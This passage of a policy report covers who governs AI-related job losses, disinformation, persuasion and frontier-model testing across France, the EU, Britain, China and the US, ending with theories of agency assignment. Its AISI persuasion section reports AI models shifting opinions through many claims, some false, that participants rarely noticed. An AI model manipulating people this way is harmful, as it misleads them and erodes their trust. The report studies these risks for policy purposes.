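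Employers also have to judge whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI. This can be hard if, for example, a company buys an AI system in the same month that it loses a large customer, and then dismisses 50 people. New York's experience suggests that asking employers isn't enough. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the state has required employers since 2025 to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI was involved, and that none has cited it. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November 2026, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted.

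Challenger's count is national, while New York's includes only notices filed under one state's law. Companies may also be more willing to tell investors that AI is saving them money than to tick a box on a government form, which gains them little. Challenger's number counts the cuts that employers attribute to AI, which is not quite the same as the number of jobs AI has replaced.

Other states are adopting disclosure rules anyway. Connecticut's took effect in October, and California's, which will take effect in July 2027, includes a quarterly public summary of jobs displaced by technology. A broader New York bill would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. It was waiting for the governor's signature in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

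A House discussion draft from June would require more detail. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused and list any attempts to retrain the workers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. The draft protects estimates made in good faith, which is fair to employers but means the percentages could be little better than guesses.

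The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, relies less on employers' explanations. It would put the Labor Department's hub into law, let the department hire up to 20 experts at a time, and have the Census Bureau track moves between jobs in at least 15 occupations, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025). Palagashvili suggested going further by linking companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, so that statisticians could compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. The comparison would be imperfect because growing companies may be quicker to buy AI, but managers would not have to estimate how many of 50 dismissals were due to AI and how many to a lost customer.

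Only one of these bills is built around developers' own records. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, from Warner and Republican Ted Budd, would let AI companies and their business customers send the Labor Department anonymised totals showing what kinds of tasks people use AI for, where they use it, and how old they are. Reporting would be voluntary, so a developer that noticed its model rapidly taking over translators' work could lawfully withhold that information, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would publish combined figures without naming the companies, and could go to court only over deliberate misrepresentation.

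### Is labour left out of frontier-AI oversight?

Government work on AI risk mostly leaves out job losses. They are not part of the American threshold for covered frontier models, the stated priorities of AISI and INESIA, or the four systemic risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess. The code also calls for companies to consider other risks to society, and gives economic security as an example, so a developer could choose to examine job losses. The AI Act has separate rules for systems that help to hire, manage or dismiss people, but these are about treating workers properly and don't prevent an employer from replacing large numbers of staff with AI.

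Governments do not entirely exclude job losses from their work on AI risk. Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* discusses job displacement in the same chapter as bioweapons, and the House draft from June covers layoff notices and frontier-model safety in one bill. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the country cannot prepare for changes it isn't measuring. So far, though, governments have mostly studied AI's effects on labour rather than requiring developers to assess them before release.

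There are good reasons to keep responsibility for job losses separate from responsibility for dangerous AI models. A model that gives dangerous help with a virus is a problem as soon as it is released, whereas jobs disappear as companies buy the technology, reorganise and decide what to do with their staff. Labour ministries also have tools, such as unemployment benefits, that work whether a job was lost to AI or to a bankruptcy. Palagashvili told senators that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, and Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptable measures rather than sweeping intervention.

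Testing models for danger would also be awkward in the case of job loss, because the ability that threatens a job is usually the one customers pay for. Unlike the ability to make toxins, the ability to do an accountant's work is a selling point for many models. If an institute could hold back a model for being good at accounting, it would hold back much of what makes AI useful.

The case against separation is mainly about time. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that several leading developers and some economists think large effects are possible within one to five years, although other economists expect modest ones in the near term. If large effects do come that soon, the existing tools may be too slow. GovAI also asks in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* whether training schemes could grow quickly enough. A ministry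 that waits for the unemployment rate to rise before expanding these schemes will have lost months.

Evidence about what models can do at work is available before government surveys detect changes in employment. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Developers can also see which tasks people give their models. For example, a developer might notice a surge in routine audit work from an accountancy firm long before a government survey found fewer trainees. But the developer could not tell whether the firm was hiring less or taking on more clients. To find out, someone would have to combine the usage data with hiring and payroll records, which labour and statistical agencies are better placed to obtain.

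The argument for separation is strong for benefits and training, but much weaker for evidence. A testing institute does not need to run job centres to warn a labour ministry that the next model can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks. The PREPARE Act takes a small step by inviting the Commerce testing centre to a workshop on measuring AI's effects on work, but it would not give the Labor Department access to the centre's test results. Developers might object if the centre passed those results to labour economists, and they can withdraw their cooperation.

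## Who is responsible for AI-made disinformation and deception?

Suppose a fake video shows a well-known politician recommending an investment scheme. A hostile government may have made it to discredit the politician, a social network may have shown it to millions of people because it attracted clicks, and some viewers may have lost their savings. Governments that treat the problem mainly as a foreign attack assign it to defence, intelligence or foreign-policy officials. Those that blame a badly run platform assign it to a media or digital regulator, and those that treat it as consumer fraud assign it to a consumer-protection agency.

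All of these views can be right about the same video, so in most countries several agencies own this risk. None of them covers all of it. A security service will usually ignore domestic lies, for example, and a consumer agency can do little about a false political claim if nobody is selling anything.

### France's detection service

France set up a service, VIGINUM, in 2021 to deal with foreign threats. It belongs to the SGDSN, the prime minister's security office, and had 56 staff at the end of 2024, according to the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. At a hearing in May 2026, its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said that the armed forces ministry runs offensive information operations, the foreign ministry handles influence abroad, and VIGINUM protects online debate at home (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026).

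VIGINUM takes on a case only if it meets four legal criteria:

1. A foreign actor, which need not be a state, is directly or indirectly involved.
2. The content is clearly inaccurate or misleading.
3. Somebody is deliberately spreading it on a massive scale by artificial or automated means.
4. It threatens the nation's fundamental interests.

VIGINUM's staff look for fake accounts, cloned websites and links between them, and spend little time on the claims themselves. VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told MPs that only about 20% of operations invent something false, while the rest exploit true material (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026). A fact-checker would miss most of them. Focusing on how material spreads also helps VIGINUM avoid becoming what Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, called a "ministry of truth".

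VIGINUM may use only publicly accessible content, and it does not monitor French people who spread falsehoods on their own initiative. The data-protection authority and an independent ethics committee supervise it. It collects clues about who is behind an operation, but it is not an intelligence service, and those services have to find the proof. Brillant said that his staff could link an operation to a known network within six hours, but a new network sometimes took two and a half months, longer than many election campaigns.

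In February 2026 a government decree loosened one of these limits. VIGINUM had been able to collect data only from platforms with more than five million visitors a month, but some operations began on much smaller ones. The decree removed that threshold and let VIGINUM keep data for longer. In return, the ethics committee gained more say over VIGINUM's daily work.

Most of the networks that VIGINUM follows now use generative AI to produce articles, images, videos and comments. The motive is sometimes commercial. In December 2025 a young man in Burkina Faso advertised his video-making services by posting an AI-made video of a coup in France, which got more than 17 million views. Dhiver said that such for-profit operations had grown very quickly because platforms pay people whose posts attract attention. A security service that exposes these people still cannot change how the platforms pay them.

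### The French elections of 2026 and 2027

Before the municipal elections of March 2026, France created a network, chaired by Roche, to protect the vote. It included VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the media regulator Arcom, the campaign-finance commission and others. The network published a weekly bulletin of its findings, even when it had found nothing.

*Ingérences numériques étrangères* (Pédech, 2026), an interview with Dhiver, describes four foreign operations that VIGINUM identified. One pro-Russian network copied a Paris candidate's campaign website to mislead voters about his programme, and another made fake news reports in the style of real broadcasters and newspapers. A third operation used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites. The fourth attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise. VIGINUM traced this operation to an actor in Israel but could not tell from open sources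 whether anyone had paid for it.

VIGINUM and the network report fake accounts that break a platform's own rules, and the platform decides what to do. They cannot order it to remove anything. Roche found the platforms more cooperative than usual during the campaign and thought the weekly bulletins had probably helped. But the operators can start again. VIGINUM had attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516, which copied the candidate's website, by May 2025 and more than 160 by April 2026.

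The harm these operations do is hard to judge. VIGINUM judged that the four had little visibility, but a representative of a targeted party told Euronews (2026) that posts which had circulated for about four hours had certainly affected the second round. Visibility alone does not show whether an operation changed votes, so VIGINUM's assessment cannot settle this disagreement. Under French law, the courts decide whether an operation distorted a vote. At the April hearing, an MP from the far-right Rassemblement National argued that the whole problem was exaggerated, citing a 2025 VIGINUM report that put false information at 0.16% of the time French people spend on media.

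Publicizing disinformation can also backfire. According to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026), fake content about three likely presidential candidates got wide press coverage in the summer of 2026, but very few people had seen it directly. Dhiver thinks the pro-Russian networks care more about being talked about than about being believed. If she is right, a bulletin that warns voters may also give the operators some of the attention they want.

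In October, the French interior minister counted about a hundred online foreign interference operations aimed at the 2027 presidential election since the summer (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). The Senate was then examining a bill to strengthen the state's tools against such operations, which senators thought too weak.

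The choice of owner creates two difficulties. The first is independence, because the government appoints the official who chairs the election network. François Piquemal, an MP from La France Insoumise, asked ministers in the Assemblée nationale whether they wanted to add a "state secret" to the foreign interference by withholding a report. Roche himself has said it is an open question whether a more independent body should do the job in 2027. The second difficulty is open propaganda. Someone with 60 million followers can reach French voters without fake accounts, but Roche and Dhiver both said that accounts in the American MAGA movement mostly fall outside VIGINUM's remit because they do not hide who they are.

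### Sweden and the EU's diplomats

Roche named Sweden among the countries whose approach is closest to France's. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022 and answers to the defence ministry. Like VIGINUM, it detects foreign influence operations, but preparing the public has been central to its job from the start. It trains officials and journalists, supports municipalities and funds research. VIGINUM has been taking on similar work. It has had a formal duty to inform the public since February 2026, and it has a new training academy.

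The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, has had a team working on Russian disinformation since 2015. It publishes examples, analyses foreign networks and helps member states warn one another. In late 2025 the Commission added the European Democracy Shield, a plan that includes a centre for democratic resilience. A French Senate report presents the plan as a coordinated European response. But France has insisted that the centre must not become a "European VIGINUM" that monitors national debates or collects data on them. French officials consider that work a matter of national sovereignty, so the EU depends on its members for much of the detection.

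### Regulators of platforms and AI content

The EU has much stronger powers when it treats disinformation as a platform problem. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. The Commission supervises these platforms with the help of national regulators such as Arcom, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act leaves lawful falsehoods legal and focuses on whether a platform's design makes the damage worse.

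In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data, which outsiders need to find manipulation. Arcom's *Rapport sur la campagne des élections municipales 2026* calls for the Digital Services Act's transparency tools, including researchers' access to data, to work in practice. VIGINUM also documents cases for Arcom and the Commission, which gives its findings some legal weight they would otherwise lack. The AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them, with exceptions for uses such as satire. Under the Act's timetable, this duty began in August 2026.

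In Britain the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Platforms must deal with illegal content, including material that breaks foreign interference law, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom has no power over most lawful falsehoods aimed at adults. Before its break-up, DSIT ran a separate unit, the National Security Online Information Team, which looked for information threats and could flag posts to platforms but not order their removal. In 2023 civil-liberties campaigners complained that the team's predecessor had collected posts by journalists and politicians who criticised government policy.

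The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most detailed labelling rules. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if they find it. If the label is missing but the content looks AI-made, they must mark the content as suspected AI. The labels show whether AI made the content, not whether it is true, so a false story written by a person doesn't need one. The Cyberspace Administration polices rumours under other rules. Because it also decides which political views may appear online, it can treat criticism of the government as disinformation.

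### The American closures

The United States used to have several units for foreign influence operations. Since the start of 2025, the Trump administration has closed or shrunk all four of the main ones:

- **State Department.** Congress let the legal authority of the Global Engagement Center lapse in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025.
- **FBI.** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. It had investigated foreign operations and warned technology companies about them.
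- **Office of the Director of National Intelligence.** In August 2025 the office announced that it would dismantle its Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate unit and move its core functions elsewhere.
- **CISA.** The cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on disinformation on leave in February 2025 and ended funding for a centre that shared threat information among election offices.

The case for closing them rests on free speech. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of pressing platforms to suppress Americans' opinions. A request from the FBI or the White House can feel like a threat to a company that those offices might investigate or regulate. Officials can also be wrong about what is false, and a post that looks like Russian propaganda may be an American's sincere opinion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme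 Court found that the people suing over such contacts had no standing, so it did not decide whether the government had violated the Constitution.

This is a good argument against officials flagging Americans' posts, but a weaker one against studying a foreign intelligence service's fake accounts or telling a county clerk about them. France tries to separate these activities by limiting VIGINUM to foreign networks and having an outside committee check its work. American officials could have tried similar limits, although critics might have doubted that the agencies would keep to them.

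The security argument is that foreign operations are improving while the government is getting worse at warning people. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubts whether the American system can adapt fast enough. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, cites sources who described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the November 2026 midterm elections, just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce. According to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. Intelligence officials were still tracking Russia, China and Iran but had trouble passing on what they learned. This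 evidence of weaker defences does not show that an attack succeeded.

Some of the work continues. *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the two agencies issued a joint alert on 16 October about AI-powered threats to the midterms. The FBI can still investigate crimes by foreign agents, and the Treasury can impose sanctions. But *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reports critics' view that the administration has undermined CISA, so election officials may wonder how much they can rely on it.

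### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC still protects consumers under the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. Many of its AI cases are about exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it had scored 53% in a test.

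Tools that help other people deceive are a harder case. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake reviews from very little information. Under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, finding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. It can still seek penalties from businesses that knowingly buy or post fake reviews, including AI-written ones. The FTC has therefore moved responsibility from the toolmaker towards the user, who may be much harder to find.

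Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, raise concerns about a different kind of deception. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test these products for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

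Congress gave the FTC a more specific job on intimate deepfakes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise platforms that don't.

The FTC has limited authority over disinformation. It has no authority over a foreign government's propaganda, and the First Amendment protects most political speech, even when it is false. In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited complaints from people whose posts had been restricted by platforms. The European Commission, by contrast, worries that platforms do too little about harmful content.

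The table shows who mainly handles each side of the problem.

| Government | Foreign operations | Platforms and AI content | Deceived customers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | VIGINUM, intelligence services, foreign ministry | Arcom, with the European Commission | Economy ministry's consumer directorate | October 2026 |
| Sweden | Psychological Defence Agency | Telecoms regulator, with the European Commission | Consumer Agency | January 2026 |
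| European Union | Diplomatic service, relying on members | European Commission | Mostly national authorities | August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Intelligence services; DSIT's online information team until the break-up | Ofcom | Competition and Markets Authority | July 2026 |
| China | State security ministry | Cyberspace Administration | Market regulator | September 2025 |
| United States | FBI, intelligence agencies, a reduced CISA | No general regulator; FTC for intimate images | FTC | October 2026 |

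### A British measurement of AI persuasion

Britain's AISI does not regulate AI-made disinformation or deception, but it has helped produce some of the best evidence on how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that AISI researchers ran with the University of Oxford and others, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

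In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and every group of human persuaders did worse:

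| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

Debaters who returned for coaching, including practice against the AI, still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage comes largely from how much information it can supply. The claims did not have to be true, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of them were false.

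In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they could no longer detect the effect on donations. Among people who answered the policy questions again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared.

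These results come from paid volunteers who agreed to a long chat with a stranger. Most voters would probably close the window, so a campaign could not expect 13 points from everyone it contacted. Personal targeting may not add much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies conflict on whether it helps. But a campaign can hold many thousands of chatbot conversations at once, which it can't do with human debaters.

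AISI can publish such findings and discuss them with developers, but other bodies would have to act on them. The EU's AI Office is in the best position to do so because its code of practice covers harmful manipulation. VIGINUM would have trouble noticing a manipulative chatbot because it works only with public content, and chatbot conversations are private. If the chatbot were collecting money for a fake charity, police or a consumer agency could intervene. If a British campaign used one to argue about immigration and some of its claims were false, it is unclear who would intervene, because election law does not generally require claims about policy to be true.

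## Why does a risk land with one agency rather than another?

In France, an office under the prime minister watches for foreign disinformation, while the United States has closed or shrunk its main units for the same job. Fake videos work in much the same way in both countries, so the nature of a risk cannot alone determine which agency owns it. Political scientists have several other explanations of how governments assign tasks. Two American episodes from 2026 are good tests of them: the Treasury's sudden rise in AI policy, and the contest between the Commerce Department and the NSA over testing frontier models.

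### Five explanations

Governments may give a new task to the agency that already does the most similar work. In *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002), the political scientist Michael Ting gives the example of naval warfare, which goes to the Navy. He accepts that technical fit matters but thinks it leaves many cases unexplained. In the 1930s, policymakers could not easily tell whether food and drug advertising belonged with the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission. Experience with similar work also does not guarantee success. The Social Security Administration struggled when it took on disability insurance, while the Forest Service did well with a very mixed set of jobs.

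Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politics matters more. In Ting's summary, Moe held that the choice of agency for a task reflects what the interested legislators and lobby groups want from it. A coalition that wins a vote may lose the next election, so it may give the task to a friendly department or an independent commission, where its opponents will find it harder to interfere.

James Q. Wilson, writing in the same year, described agencies that avoided new work even when it was close to what they already did. The FBI resisted narcotics investigations, and the Air Force neglected transporting other services' troops and equipment. Wilson thought that new tasks could blur an agency's sense of mission, add costs and create more ways to fail. Ting objects that a legislature could cover the costs, and that failure deters an agency only if somebody punishes it. Still, Gersen's *Designing Agencies*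 (2011) reports only mixed support for the common assumption that agencies always try to expand. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

A fourth explanation is that presidents shape agencies' duties for political reasons. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) studies the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. The paper argues that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress, but mainly because the reorganisation could advance domestic policies that had little to do with terrorism. Agencies that moved into the department got security duties without extra budgets, so they had to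 take resources from their older work.

The last explanation is framing. Officials who call something a security problem tend to send it to security agencies. Cuéllar's *"Securing" the Nation* describes how President Roosevelt combined bureaus for health, education and social insurance in a new Federal Security Agency in 1939, and presented their work as part of the country's ability to face foreign threats. This widened support for his domestic programmes when the coalition behind them was weakening. It also gave him more control over the bureaus, so framing and presidential control can be hard to tell apart. Similarly, on a smaller scale, British ministers changed the emphasis of the AI Safety Institute when they renamed it the AI Security Institute.

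### Ting's model of one agency or two

Ting modeled part of this debate mathematically. A legislature can assign two tasks to one agency or split them between two. Each task either succeeds or fails. The agency assigned a task chooses its probability of success, φ, at a cost of mφ², so doubling that probability quadruples the cost. A higher m means a more expensive task. The legislature values each success at 1, and the agency values it at w, which may be more or less than 1. For simplicity, failure is worth nothing to anyone.

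Suppose first that the legislature offers no reward for results. The agency picks the φ that maximizes wφ − mφ². A small increase in φ is worth w per unit and costs 2mφ per unit, so the agency raises φ until the two are equal, at φ = w/(2m), if its budget allows. It keeps any unspent money as slack, which it can use for things the legislature never asked for.

Suppose a department both promotes an industry and guards against its harms. Both tasks have m = 1, and the department values a success at 1 for growth and 0.2 for safety. It picks 0.5 for growth and 0.1 for safety, which costs 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The legislature would like 0.5 for both. The table shows what happens when the legislature changes the budget or the agency.

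| Arrangement | Budget | Growth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One department with enough money | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One department with a tight shared budget | 0.13 | about 0.35 | about 0.07 |
| The same, with 0.01 reserved for safety | 0.13 | about 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Separate safety agency with the same values | 0.01 or any larger sum | – | 0.1 |
| Separate safety agency that values safety at 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.5 |

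When money is short, the department keeps growth and safety in the same five-to-one ratio, because that gives it the most value for its money. Safety drops by almost a third. Reserving a small sum for safety restores it and barely reduces growth, but only if the legislature can make the department respect the reservation. Ting thinks agencies often find ways around such rules. In the 1990s California's legislature imposed a new accounting system to make the state's transport department follow its spending wishes, but this had limited success.

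Giving the safety agency more money does not help beyond a certain point. An agency that values safety at 0.2 stops at 0.1 even if its budget is a hundred times what it needs. To reach 0.5, the legislature needs an agency that values safety more, perhaps because of its leaders, its staff or the people who lobby it. This goes beyond Ting's model, which assumes that splitting an agency leaves its values unchanged. Ting suggests that later work study the choice of a departmental home, because it could change those values.

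So far, two agencies do at least as well as one. A combined agency can do better if the legislature rewards results, for example with lighter oversight, more independence or better budgets in later years. The legislature can then promise the agency a large reward for succeeding at both tasks and nothing for succeeding at only one, so progress on either task makes effort on the other more worthwhile.

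Suppose agencies value each task at only 0.2. With two separate agencies, the legislature's best offer is a reward of 0.2 to each for success, and each then chooses φ = 0.2. The legislature can expect 0.4 successes. It spends 0.08 on budgets and an average of 0.08 on rewards, for a net gain of 0.24. If it combines the agencies and offers a reward of 1.2 only if both tasks succeed, the combined agency chooses φ = 0.25 on each task. The legislature can expect 0.5 successes. It spends 0.125 on budgets and an average of 0.075 on rewards, for a net gain of 0.30.

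Ting's main result is that the legislature should combine the tasks if the agency values every one of them less than the legislature does, and separate them otherwise. The department in the table values growth at exactly 1, the same as the legislature, so the rule is to separate them, though a well-designed combined agency could do equally well. If the department valued growth at 2, it would want to put too much of any shared budget into growth.

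The same problem arises with military aircraft. The Air Force has traditionally preferred to attack targets far from the front, so Ting expects it would divert money from supporting ground troops if it were the only service with aircraft. The Army and the Marine Corps care more about that support because the troops are their own.

The model depends on several assumptions. The legislature knows what the agency values and sees the results, but cannot see how hard the agency tried. The legislature keeps its promises and cannot impose fines. Only one agency handles each task, everything happens in a single round, and combining tasks saves no money. The president matters only by influencing what agencies value.

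Some of these assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The same engineers and computers can help test both a model's hacking skills and its biology skills, so a combined agency may be cheaper. It is also hard to tell whether an agency is succeeding at preventing a rare disaster, because a year without one may just be luck. And in 2026 the president, not Congress, assigned most of the American tasks.

### Treasury after Mythos

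At the start of 2026, the US Treasury had very little to do with AI policy. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Many of them were already in Washington for another event, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reports that the Treasury then asked for access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities.

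Technical fit explains this first response well. The Treasury is responsible for helping to protect the financial sector, and one of its offices shares information about cyber threats and coordinates the response to incidents. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) links Bessent's involvement to warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Banks feared an outage that would leave them struggling to send money.

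It is harder to explain why Trump's June order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, which covers critical infrastructure in general, not just finance. The think tank CSIS notes in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that much of the government's cyber expertise was in Homeland Security, the defence department and the office of the National Cyber Director. It attributes the choice to the importance of the financial sector and to Treasury Secretary Bessent's own activity.

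Calling Mythos a cyber threat would not have been enough to bring in the Treasury, because cyber threats fall more naturally to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Calling it a threat to the banks did point to the Treasury. Framing is therefore part of the explanation, but Bessent, whose department gained from that framing, helped establish it by meeting the banks on the first day. CISA's staff shortage may also have contributed, although none of the five explanations covers in much detail what happens when the obvious owner is weak.

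Wilson's explanation works less well here, because Bessent did not avoid the work. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he argued with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over their roles and thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Wilson's explanation could still cover risks to payments, since keeping payments running is arguably central to the Treasury's mission, but it does not cover flaws in the software that runs a water plant.

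Moe's explanation is plausible because banks are powerful and have long dealt with the Treasury, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the Treasury to run the clearinghouse. The clearest lobbying came from technology executives. Trump cancelled a signing of the order planned for 21 May after they objected, and the period of early government access to models fell from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30 in the final text, CSIS reports. The companies seem to have influenced how much access the government would get more than which department would lead.

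Like the founding of Homeland Security, the order gave agencies new duties in response to a scare. A president cannot create new funding by executive order, so if the Treasury's staff now spend their time on software flaws, some older work may suffer. But the rest of the theory fits badly, because much of the pressure came from a cabinet secretary who thought a White House official was too slow, and there is no sign that Trump wanted to weaken the Treasury's other programmes.

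In September, Bessent was a frontrunner to become Trump's "AI czar" and had just held talks on AI with China, according to Gold and Talcott's *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (2026). Three days after that report, Trump ruled him out because he was doing well at the Treasury, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The coordinating role went to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Theories about agencies don't easily explain a decision like this, which may have depended on the president's opinion of one man.

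Ting's model is more useful for predicting what the Treasury will do with its new task. A department that cares most about banks may fix banking software first and leave hospitals waiting, especially if money is tight. The June order reduces this danger by making CISA responsible for helping rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. Congress could check whether the order has worked by comparing how quickly patches reach banks and hospitals.

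### The contest between Commerce and the NSA

In May, Cairncross's office proposed a large centre for evaluating AI models under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce already had its own testing centre, CAISI. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Commerce officials argued companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies and other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons programme. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

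Both sides could argue that their agency was technically suited to the work. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) similarly argues for sharing the work, because the intelligence agencies know most about cyber operations, CAISI had a head start in testing models, and biological weapons are not the NSA's speciality.

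If expertise alone had decided the matter, Commerce and the NSA would therefore have shared the testing, with the NSA handling the cyber part. The June order instead gave Commerce only a consulting role. The Next Web reports that the draft Trump refused to sign in May contained a formal mandate for Commerce's CAISI. CSIS compared a leaked draft with the final order and mentions no such change, so it is uncertain whether Commerce lost a larger role at the last minute.

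The way officials framed the risk best explains the June result. Mythos had alarmed them because it was good at hacking, so they wrote a test for hacking and gave the judgement to an agency that specialises in hacking. But framing cannot explain what happened next. Officials still saw the models as a cyber threat in October, when *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the voluntary reviews were being managed within Commerce. The reviews had already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

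Commerce's recovery fits Moe's explanation better. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper asking for CAISI to evaluate frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still praised the order, which suggests that the NSA's role was not a serious obstacle for OpenAI. But the system is voluntary, so the NSA cannot force developers to bring it their models, and their preference for one agency over another strongly influences which one matters in practice. This evidence is only circumstantial, since Commerce's existing staff and agreements may also have made it the easier place to run the reviews.

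The NSA did not behave like the reluctant agencies in Wilson's examples. Its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But wanting access to models is different from wanting responsibility for their risks. A powerful model is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones. Deciding whether a model will obey its developer is much further from the NSA's mission, and a mistake could be very embarrassing. If the NSA refused that job, Wilson's explanation would look much stronger.

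The White House also increased its own control. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's head after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reports. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House from the centre, by then called CAISSI. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Cairncross, whose office had wanted to put testing under the intelligence director, would therefore share control of Commerce's testers.

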